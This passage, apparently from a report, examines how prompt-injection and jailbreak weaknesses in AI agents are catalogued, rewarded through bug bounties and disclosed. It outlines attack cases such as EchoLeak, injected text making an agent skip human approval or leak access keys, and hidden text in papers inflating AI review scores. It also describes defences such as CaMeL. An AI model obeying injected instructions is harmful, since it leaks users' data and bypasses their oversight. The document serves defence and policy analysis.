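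Neither change separates instructions from data inside the model. Gruss told Goldman that agents' basic flaw is using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting fix would require a fundamental redesign. Another chain of flaws, which the security firm Varonis found and named CoSnitch, let Copilot leak data in 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported that Microsoft had patched it, again on its servers, but that the technique might work on other AI models. CoSnitch started from malicious web addresses rather than an email, so it doesn't show that the EchoLeak repair failed.

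By waiting for a complete fix, Aim imposed a fix requirement on itself. It could meet the requirement because it had reported one route through one product. If it had waited for Microsoft to separate trusted from untrusted text, it might still be waiting. But Aim didn't present the weakness as solved, because it described the design flaw on the same day that it announced the repair. (It also offered its clients protection for AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to stress the wider problem.)

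In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Willison considers any system exposed if it combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

### Separate entries for separate products

EchoLeak's CVE entry includes very little of this. GCVE's copy of the entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and describes the flaw in one sentence, which mentions "Ai command injection". Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical). Staff at the American government's vulnerability database scored it 7.5 (high) because they did not think that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component or let anyone alter data.

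MITRE, which maintains the catalogue of weakness types, added one for prompt injection, CWE-1427, in November 2024, but the EchoLeak entry doesn't use it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the entry last changed that August, lists the flaw under command injection. Microsoft's entry now uses a still broader type that covers all kinds of injection. A search for CWE-1427 would therefore miss EchoLeak. Microsoft's choice is defensible, because under MITRE's guidance a different type might suit attacks in which the text comes from a third party. Specialists don't agree on one label anyway, and the personal reference page *Prompt Injection* matches the problem to six different CWE types.

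By mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a list in a Luxembourg vulnerability database, had 29 entries for prompt injection. By comparison, VulnCheck, a single numbering organisation, had issued 8,311 entries of all kinds in the previous 180 days. The table shows five of the 29 alongside EchoLeak.

| CVE number | Product | Weakness type | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | CWE-74 | Update on Microsoft's servers |
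| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | CWE-1427 | New version |
| CVE-2026-96893 | GitLab | CWE-1427 | New version |
| CVE-2026-18733 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | CWE-1427 | New version |
| CVE-2026-123653 | DeepSeek-Reasonix | CWE-1427, CWE-349 | New version |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS | CWE-1427 | None listed |

The entries are separate because the CVE rules give a number to each flaw that a programmer can fix on its own. This is often reasonable. In the Amazon case, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), injected text could make an agent skip the step where a person approves its commands. An approval step that the model can switch off is an ordinary design mistake, and a new version can correct it. But an administrator who installs that version still has an agent that injected text can mislead in other ways, and the entry's description includes no warning of this.

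The two GitLab entries are 20 months apart and have the same title. The earlier bug, listed in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, let an attacker read the contents of a private issue. The later one, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-96893* (2026), could have let a user slip text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands in other people's names. GitLab fixed both. A reader could take them for unrelated bugs or wrongly assume that the first fix had failed.

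Some entries are too brief to classify from their text. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) concerns a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in Word, and its *CVE-2025-59286* (2025) concerns one in Copilot Chat. Both flaws became public on the same day with a score of 9.3 and the same sentence about "command injection", so readers can't tell whether the command was a prompt.

### The catalogue entry for the class

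MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes the type itself much more fully and makes clear that the weakness is structural. It explains that language models process all instructions as legitimate, so they often cannot separate out the malicious ones.

MITRE is more optimistic about mitigation and rates the effectiveness of cleaning up the input as "High". That rating is fair for its first example, a program that expects two catalogue numbers and can reject anything else, but an assistant that reads email has to accept ordinary sentences. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

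In MITRE's second example, the developer adds a line to the prompt telling the model to refuse requests for a secret, and MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated". In the 2025 audit of language-model defences, adapted attacks nearly always defeated two defences that relied on added instructions. MITRE also suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt altogether, which is much better advice. Still, a reader who skips to the list of mitigations will think the weakness is much easier to patch than the description suggests.

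### Reports that vendors closed

Some findings never get a CVE entry. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and other researchers showed that one pattern of prompt injection could hijack coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub and steal the access keys they held. All three companies confirmed the findings and paid for them. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rated the problem critical and put some mitigations in place, while GitHub classed it as a known architectural limitation.

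The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so people using older versions had no warning. According to ThreatCluster, Anthropic's final severity score was 9.4, slightly above the score Microsoft gave EchoLeak, so severity evidently doesn't determine whether a flaw gets a CVE entry.

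Microsoft also turned down four reports about Copilot from an engineer, John Russell. At least one involved prompt injection that exposed Copilot's hidden instructions. TecnetOne reported that Microsoft did not think the four reports met its criteria for a vulnerability. ThreatCluster described a wider habit among AI vendors of calling flaws in their models "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk". These examples can't show how often vendors reject such reports, since most closed reports stay private.

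The vendors have a case, because a CVE entry is of little use to administrators if every version has the weakness, and a list of every way to fool a model would never end. But if a company assigns CVE numbers only to the findings it can patch and closes the rest as known limitations, the CVE list will fill with patchable flaws, just as it would under a strict fix requirement.

Lack of a fix doesn't explain every omission. Anthropic had mitigations for Guan's finding and still issued no number, perhaps because no rule required one or because it preferred less publicity. The omissions also affect the database more than public knowledge, since Guan and Russell were both free to publish.

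### A detector attached to an attack

Academic papers on prompt injection often include a defence. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied authors who hide instructions in invisible text in their papers to get good reviews from AI systems. An earlier search had found such instructions in 18 preprints. The researchers added hidden text to 100 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and had three commercial models review them. The strongest attacks raised two of the models' scores close to the maximum of 10, while GPT-5's average rose from 5.7 to 7.0.

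They then tried a simple detector by telling the model to look for manipulative instructions before giving a score. They tested it on one model, DeepSeek-Chat, first against a fixed attack and then against an adaptive one written to avoid detection.

| Test on 100 papers | Attacks detected | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 7.06 |
| Attack, no detector | – | 10.00 |
| Attack with detector | 99 | 7.27 |
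| Adaptive attack with detector | 24 | 8.11 |

The 99% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the detector's instructions included phrases from hidden prompts the researchers had already collected. With the detector on, the average score returned almost to normal, but 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their usual score and 17 more than 1.5 points below. Zhou and colleagues report no test on papers without hidden text, so a conference couldn't tell how often the detector would flag an honest author's paper.

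The last row mostly determines whether a section like this informs readers or merely satisfies an expectation. If the researchers had stopped at the 99% result, a conference organiser might have installed the detector and looked no further. Instead they attacked their own defence and put the result in the abstract. Readers learn that a simple filter catches careless cheats but misses most careful ones. Evasion also weakens the attack, since the adaptive version raised the average by about 1 point instead of 3. The researchers made only one attempt per paper, so a more persistent attacker might recover some of that difference.

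The paper doesn't explain why the researchers included a defence, and they may simply have thought it useful. If reviewers do want something on defence in every attack paper, a failed test of an obvious idea is worth more than an untested recommendation.

### Limiting what injected text can do

Even if models can't be made resistant to prompt injection, developers may still be able to secure the systems around them. David C recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what an agent can do, and points to two 2025 publications on designing them.

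The first, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* by Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced a system called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the latest invoice and email the total to their accountant. CaMeL gives the request to one model, which writes a short program with a step for each action. That model never sees the invoice. A second model reads the invoice and returns the total, but it can't send email or use any other tool. Hidden text in the invoice might make the second model return the wrong total, but the text can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.

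CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against rules before every action. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an outsider's email. CaMeL provides some of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because it fixes the structure of the task before it reads any untrusted text.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an agent with no defence completed 84%. The design doesn't suit tasks that the agent can't plan in advance. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague requests by email, the agent has to read the email before it can write the plan.

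CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions and the flow of data. An injected email can still produce a false summary, and small amounts of information might leak indirectly. The guarantee also depends on somebody writing good rules. When the rules don't permit an action, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it, but a user who gets many such questions may stop reading them.

The second publication, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six ways to build an agent and works through ten applications, including a customer-service chatbot and a coding assistant. In all six patterns, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that matters. In the strictest pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Text injected into the results therefore can't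 influence the model, but the agent can do very little. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and advise developers to build agents for particular jobs.

David C quotes a simpler rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, once Copilot had read an outsider's email, it could not have opened company files for the rest of the task. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also have blocked an honest request to compare a supplier's email with last year's contract.

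These designs came after researchers had openly described a weakness they couldn't fix. Reddy and Gujral credit Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that hidden text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules, when nobody had an effective defence. That same year, Willison, who had argued that filters would never catch everything, proposed dividing the work between two models. CaMeL builds on that idea. A rule requiring a tested fix could have delayed the 2023 demonstration by two years.

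Redesigning agents could eventually make the CVE list more accurate too. Vulnerability databases list SQL injection as thousands of separate product bugs, which is fair because each programmer failed to use an available safe method. If developers come to regard designs like CaMeL as normal practice, an agent that lets a stranger's email control its tools will likewise be its developer's mistake. For now, such designs place the tightest restrictions on many of the most useful agents.

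## Bug bounty rules at AI companies

Bug bounties can reward reports of structural weaknesses. GitHub paid Aonan Guan and other researchers for hijacking its coding agent, even though it classed the flaw as a known architectural limitation. But each company chooses what its bounty covers, and the public programmes at OpenAI and Google mostly pay for problems that staff can deal with one at a time. Bounties can also restrict what the finder may publish.

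### OpenAI's rules in 2023

In April 2023, OpenAI announced a bug bounty with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). It ran on Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports and payments for many companies. OpenAI wanted reports of ordinary security flaws, such as faults in how its services check a user's identity. It would not pay for reports about the model's answers unless those answers also caused a security problem in one of its services.

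OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty and asked people to report them on a separate form. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes OpenAI's explanation from the Bugcrowd page that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that dealing with them often takes substantial research.

This fix requirement is unusually explicit, though it applied only to payment. OpenAI still wanted to hear about weaknesses it couldn't directly fix. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* that OpenAI similarly promised to credit researchers for a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change". Someone who correctly described a weakness that OpenAI then didn't fix was promised neither money nor credit.

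The bounty quickly drew attention to the flaws it covered. Within about a day, more than 500 people had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 14 reports.

### The Safety Bug Bounty of 2026

OpenAI's second public programme, which opened in March 2026, covers safety problems that don't count as conventional security flaws. It pays for reports of prompt injection when an attacker's text hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. It also pays for reports of some leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and of ways around account bans.

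OpenAI's announcement mentions "discrete remediation steps" only for flaws outside the listed categories, but the full rules seem to apply a similar test to every report. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, an issue must come from the design or implementation of a current product, allow an attacker to cause material harm, and be addressable through "a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations". OpenAI says it can't reward requests for general product improvements because the aim is to reward bug fixes. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue reported with clear recommended steps or mitigations.

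Design flaws therefore qualify if the finder can suggest a specific step to address them. This favours reports of exploits over reports of the weaknesses behind them. Suppose someone found the ChatGPT word-repetition attack today and OpenAI agreed to consider it. The finder could recommend blocking prompts that ask for endless repetition, which is a clear step but addresses only that exploit. A finder who reported that the model had memorised its training data would have to recommend training it differently, and OpenAI might call that a general product improvement.

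Prompt injection fits the rules for the same reason. Nobody can make a model immune to it, but OpenAI can often block a particular attack route in a product. Paying for a report of each route makes sense because each one can harm users.

An injection must also work at least 50% of the time. Reliable demonstrations are useful to engineers. OpenAI says they isolate a bug and show when an attacker can exploit it (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But attackers can try more than once. If a malicious email hijacks an agent 10% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends seven emails has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

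The threshold can also exclude weaknesses that have been only partly fixed. If further training reduces an attack's success rate from 80% to 40%, users are safer, but the next person to find the attack can't claim a reward for it.

Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, found that OpenAI had rewarded two safety reports in the first few days of its safety bounty, at an average of $500. The recent average in its security bounty, which had rewarded 417 flaws by then, was similar at $591.

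The top rewards for security and safety findings are much further apart. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security payments, so an exceptional finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, about 23 times the safety programme's maximum when it opened. Part of that difference reflects severity, since a break-in that exposes every customer's data is worse than most agent hijackings. The difference still gives skilled researchers a financial reason to look for conventional security flaws first.

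### Google's tests for payment

Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. It pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive information. Prompt injection can do both, so Google probably pays for the damage and doesn't count an injected instruction as a finding in itself.

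Google wants users to report bad content through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that this records the context and the model version, which staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training". OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2023 that fixing a safety problem usually requires work on the whole model, while bounties are designed for single bugs.

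Yet Google had already run a bounty for problems that it could reduce but didn't expect to remove. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, whose AI provisions the 2025 programme replaced, describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features". One example is an app that tells people which of their contacts use it. A spammer who can make unlimited searches could build a huge list of targets. Google wouldn't want to remove the feature, but limiting searches would make large-scale abuse harder. Reports of this kind could earn up to $13,337.

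Those rules also excluded structural AI weaknesses for reasons unrelated to fixes. Google paid for recovering sensitive, non-public training data but not public text. Nasr and colleagues proved that ChatGPT had memorised passages by finding them on the public web, so much of their evidence would have counted against a bounty claim. Google also excluded findings about copyrighted content, which would have ruled out the near-complete copy of a Harry Potter novel that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from another company's model.

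Google wouldn't pay for issues it already knew about. This makes sense for a bug that a programmer will patch next week, but a structural weakness can stay unfixed for years after it becomes known. During that time, the company could refuse to pay for each new demonstration because the weakness is already known.

### Private rewards for universal jailbreaks

Some companies that won't pay for jailbreaks in their public programmes pay well for universal jailbreaks in private ones. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for these into a continuing one, the Bio Bounty, and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to defeat a preset biosafety challenge. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial success.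 In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't ask participants to propose a fix.

Anthropic has run similar programmes with HackerOne, another bounty platform. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and the following year it offered up to $25,000. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that participants attacked safety classifiers, which are filters around the model, before their public release.

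Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the test used for an earlier version of those filters. Participants received ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. A week-long challenge in February 2025 drew 339 researchers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

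Outside companies also pay for jailbreaks. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offered $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI developers.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Stated reason for the scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, 2023 rules | Security flaws, $200 to $20,000 | Content of the model's answers | Safety issues are not discrete, directly fixable bugs | When OpenAI authorises it |
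| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets and account abuse, up to $7,500 | Jailbreaks and general improvements | The aim is to reward bug fixes | Same rules as the security bounty, with additions |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks, $50,000 | Jailbreaks outside the biosafety challenge | To strengthen biology safeguards | Participants sign an NDA |
| Google AI bounty, 2025 | Harm to accounts, data leaks and model theft, up to $20,000 | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injection as such | A bounty is the wrong format for content issues | Announcement gives no terms |
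| Anthropic classifier bounty, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks, up to $25,000 | Narrower jailbreaks | To test safeguards before release | General policy: agree the timing with Anthropic |

Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI, Quinn reports.

### What the company learns and what the public learns

A private bounty can teach a company more about its model's weaknesses while making the public record less accurate. In the invented example of 100 weaknesses, suppose that conferences treat all findings equally and publish half of them. Readers then see 30 patchable and 20 structural findings, so the structural share is the correct 40%. If a private programme buys 18 of the 36 structural findings that have no fix, under an agreement that bars publication, only 22 structural findings reach the conferences and 11 are published. Even though no reviewer has asked for a fix, the structural share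 in print falls to 27%.

The calculation assumes that researchers would have found and submitted those 18 weaknesses without the bounty. If they looked only because of the money, the bounty has removed nothing from the public record, and the company knows about 18 more problems. Both are probably true of some researchers. The loss to the literature is also limited because the private programmes target a narrow and dangerous class of jailbreak that many academics wouldn't want to publish in full.

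Excluding a weakness from a bounty leaves its finder free to publish it. Someone who finds an ordinary jailbreak can't get a reward from OpenAI's public programme, but also hasn't accepted that programme's confidentiality terms in exchange for one. Researchers have published many jailbreak papers, often without telling the vendor. The company may therefore be the one that doesn't hear about a weakness, and a bounty's scope is poor evidence of which weaknesses have been published.

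### Confidentiality terms

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, researchers had to keep a flaw confidential until the company's security team authorised its release. BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a summary on a developer site, says that OpenAI would typically authorise release within 90 days. That would match the length of Project Zero's deadline, but researchers still needed OpenAI's permission after the 90 days.

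Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, called the restriction "shortsighted" in an interview with TechTarget. She said the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs before they know whether they will be paid. She also argued that the public should know about flaws a company chooses not to fix, since these may still be dangerous.

That second argument is strongest for structural weaknesses. If no repair is coming, a researcher who needs the company's permission could wait indefinitely, and the company has little commercial reason to hurry.

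Bounties can discourage publication, but researchers can decline the money and publish, and a short delay protects users when a company is working on a patch. For universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, there is a good case for never publishing the working prompts. A company can still release the results without the method. Anthropic, for example, published how many people had attacked its filters and for how long, which outsiders can use to judge how much testing the filters received. OpenAI did not commit to publishing similar information in its Bio Bounty announcement.

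OpenAI's later, less strict terms (OpenAI, 2025) ask finders of security flaws not to publicise the details while the company works on a fix. Once it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", it will agree a disclosure timeline with the finder. Accepting a mitigation makes it easier to disclose flaws that no one can remove completely, but the policy sets no deadline for reaching a solution or mitigation.

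Under the same policy, OpenAI doesn't assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks or other model-safety problems. It also generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. As a result, outsiders have no standard record of many AI weaknesses.

*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy at length. In it, Anthropic tells researchers to avoid revealing even a vulnerability's existence without notice from the company, but also says that it fully supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These positions are compatible if the company agrees to a date reasonably soon, but not if it keeps asking for more time. The quoted terms set no deadline after which the researcher may publish.

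### The companies' case

The companies insist on narrow rules for a practical reason. A bounty is an offer to pay strangers, so it has to specify what earns the money. If any bad answer from a chatbot qualified, people could submit an unlimited number of claims. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. Paying for such jailbreaks would do very little for safety.

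AI has made it harder to sort real flaws from poor reports. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) reported on a freeze in Google's bounty for open-source software, at a time when technology companies say that large numbers of poorly researched, AI-generated reports are making real flaws harder to find. Vague criteria would attract more of these reports.

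Work on broad weaknesses may also require long cooperation between the company and outsiders. OpenAI has a network of vetted researchers it commissions to test its models, and a separate programme through which people can apply to study safety and misuse. A researcher investigating why a model behaves badly may get more from months of access than from a single payment. But Johnson notes that OpenAI selects the network's members and assigns their work, and that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. This arrangement suits questions the company already wants answered.

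These bounty rules don't require a finding to be fixable. In Anthropic's challenge, participants had to get detailed answers to all ten questions, and judges could check this without knowing how to repair the model. OpenAI's Bio Bounty also has a preset test. Companies can limit the cost of a bounty by restricting its topic, as both have done.

Bounties work less well when people disagree about what counts as failure. A model that flatters its users too much may be doing real harm, but a ten-question test can't easily show this, and two judges might score the same conversation differently. The companies are probably right that a bounty is the wrong tool here. They could still pay for convincing demonstrations of universal jailbreaks and many agent attacks, and treat suggested fixes as a bonus.

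### A proposal for AI flaw reports

In March 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy proposed a reporting system designed for AI. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the group's paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that many researchers who find flaws never report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. Researchers lack legal protection and have no established way to pass findings on to everyone affected.

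The group uses "flaw" much more broadly than a bounty programme uses "bug". The harms that Longpre and Appel mention include bad mental-health advice and sexual images made without the subject's consent. A developer can reduce both, but can't fix either by correcting a line of code.

Under the proposal, an outside researcher would follow a checklist for good-faith testing, then fill in a standard AI Flaw Report. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to each developer or other organisation that the flaw concerns. The researcher would document the problem, and the recipients would be mainly responsible for working out a fix. Developers would also adopt legal language that protects good-faith research and offer bounties for flaws in this wider sense.

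A coordination centre would help most with structural weaknesses, because these tend to appear in many companies' models at once and a researcher would otherwise have to contact each company separately. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a small precedent. This single notice recorded two methods that worked on a number of AI services, so readers could see that the problem was shared.

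The centre would face some of the same difficulties as the companies. If any harmful behaviour can count as a flaw, the centre could receive enormous numbers of weak or duplicate reports, which AI tools now make easy to write. Sending every developer the details of an unfixed weakness also increases the chance of a leak. Some developers might do nothing with the report, but the researcher would at least have a record that they knew about the weakness.

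### Legal protection for researchers

A flaw report is of little use if filing it risks a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, for example, may not legally count as security research.

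HackerOne published a safe harbour statement for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over authorised good-faith research and to support the researcher if a third party does. The company can then display a banner on its HackerOne page. The statement is close to what the 2025 proposal asked for, but adoption is voluntary. Johnson named no company that had adopted it at launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Johnson's request for comment.

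A promise to protect "authorized research" also lets the company decide which research to authorise. If its rules exclude jailbreaks, a researcher who studies them may be free to publish but unsure of being protected.

Legislators have not filled this gap so far. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the Disclose.io blog, examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. The bills regulate developers. One from Michigan would require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a cautious developer might respond by also refusing to help honest researchers.

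### Disclosure rules that allow for unfixable flaws

Some organisations that evaluate AI systems now have written policies for flaws that nobody can fix. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, issued its policy in August 2026 to meet an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish disclosure rules and follow them.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws, partly by whether a specific and feasible technical fix exists. For security vulnerabilities in public systems, Transluce normally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It can agree to wait longer if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the vulnerability.

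For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception and manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether the developer could fix the problem during a waiting period or whether it is an unsolved scientific problem, and whether public knowledge would help people choose safer products without helping attackers much. The lack of a fix can therefore be a reason to publish sooner, since waiting would achieve little, whereas under a fix requirement it is a reason to hold back publication.

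The division has exceptions. Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities because they are so serious, although a developer may have no specific fix for one. The lack of a patch can also be a reason to keep a flaw secret when it would mainly help malicious people. Transluce may withhold dangerous details about models that anyone can download, because their developers can't reliably update the copies already in use.

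The policy also gives companies a reason to offer legal protection. Transluce may publish without first warning the developer if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
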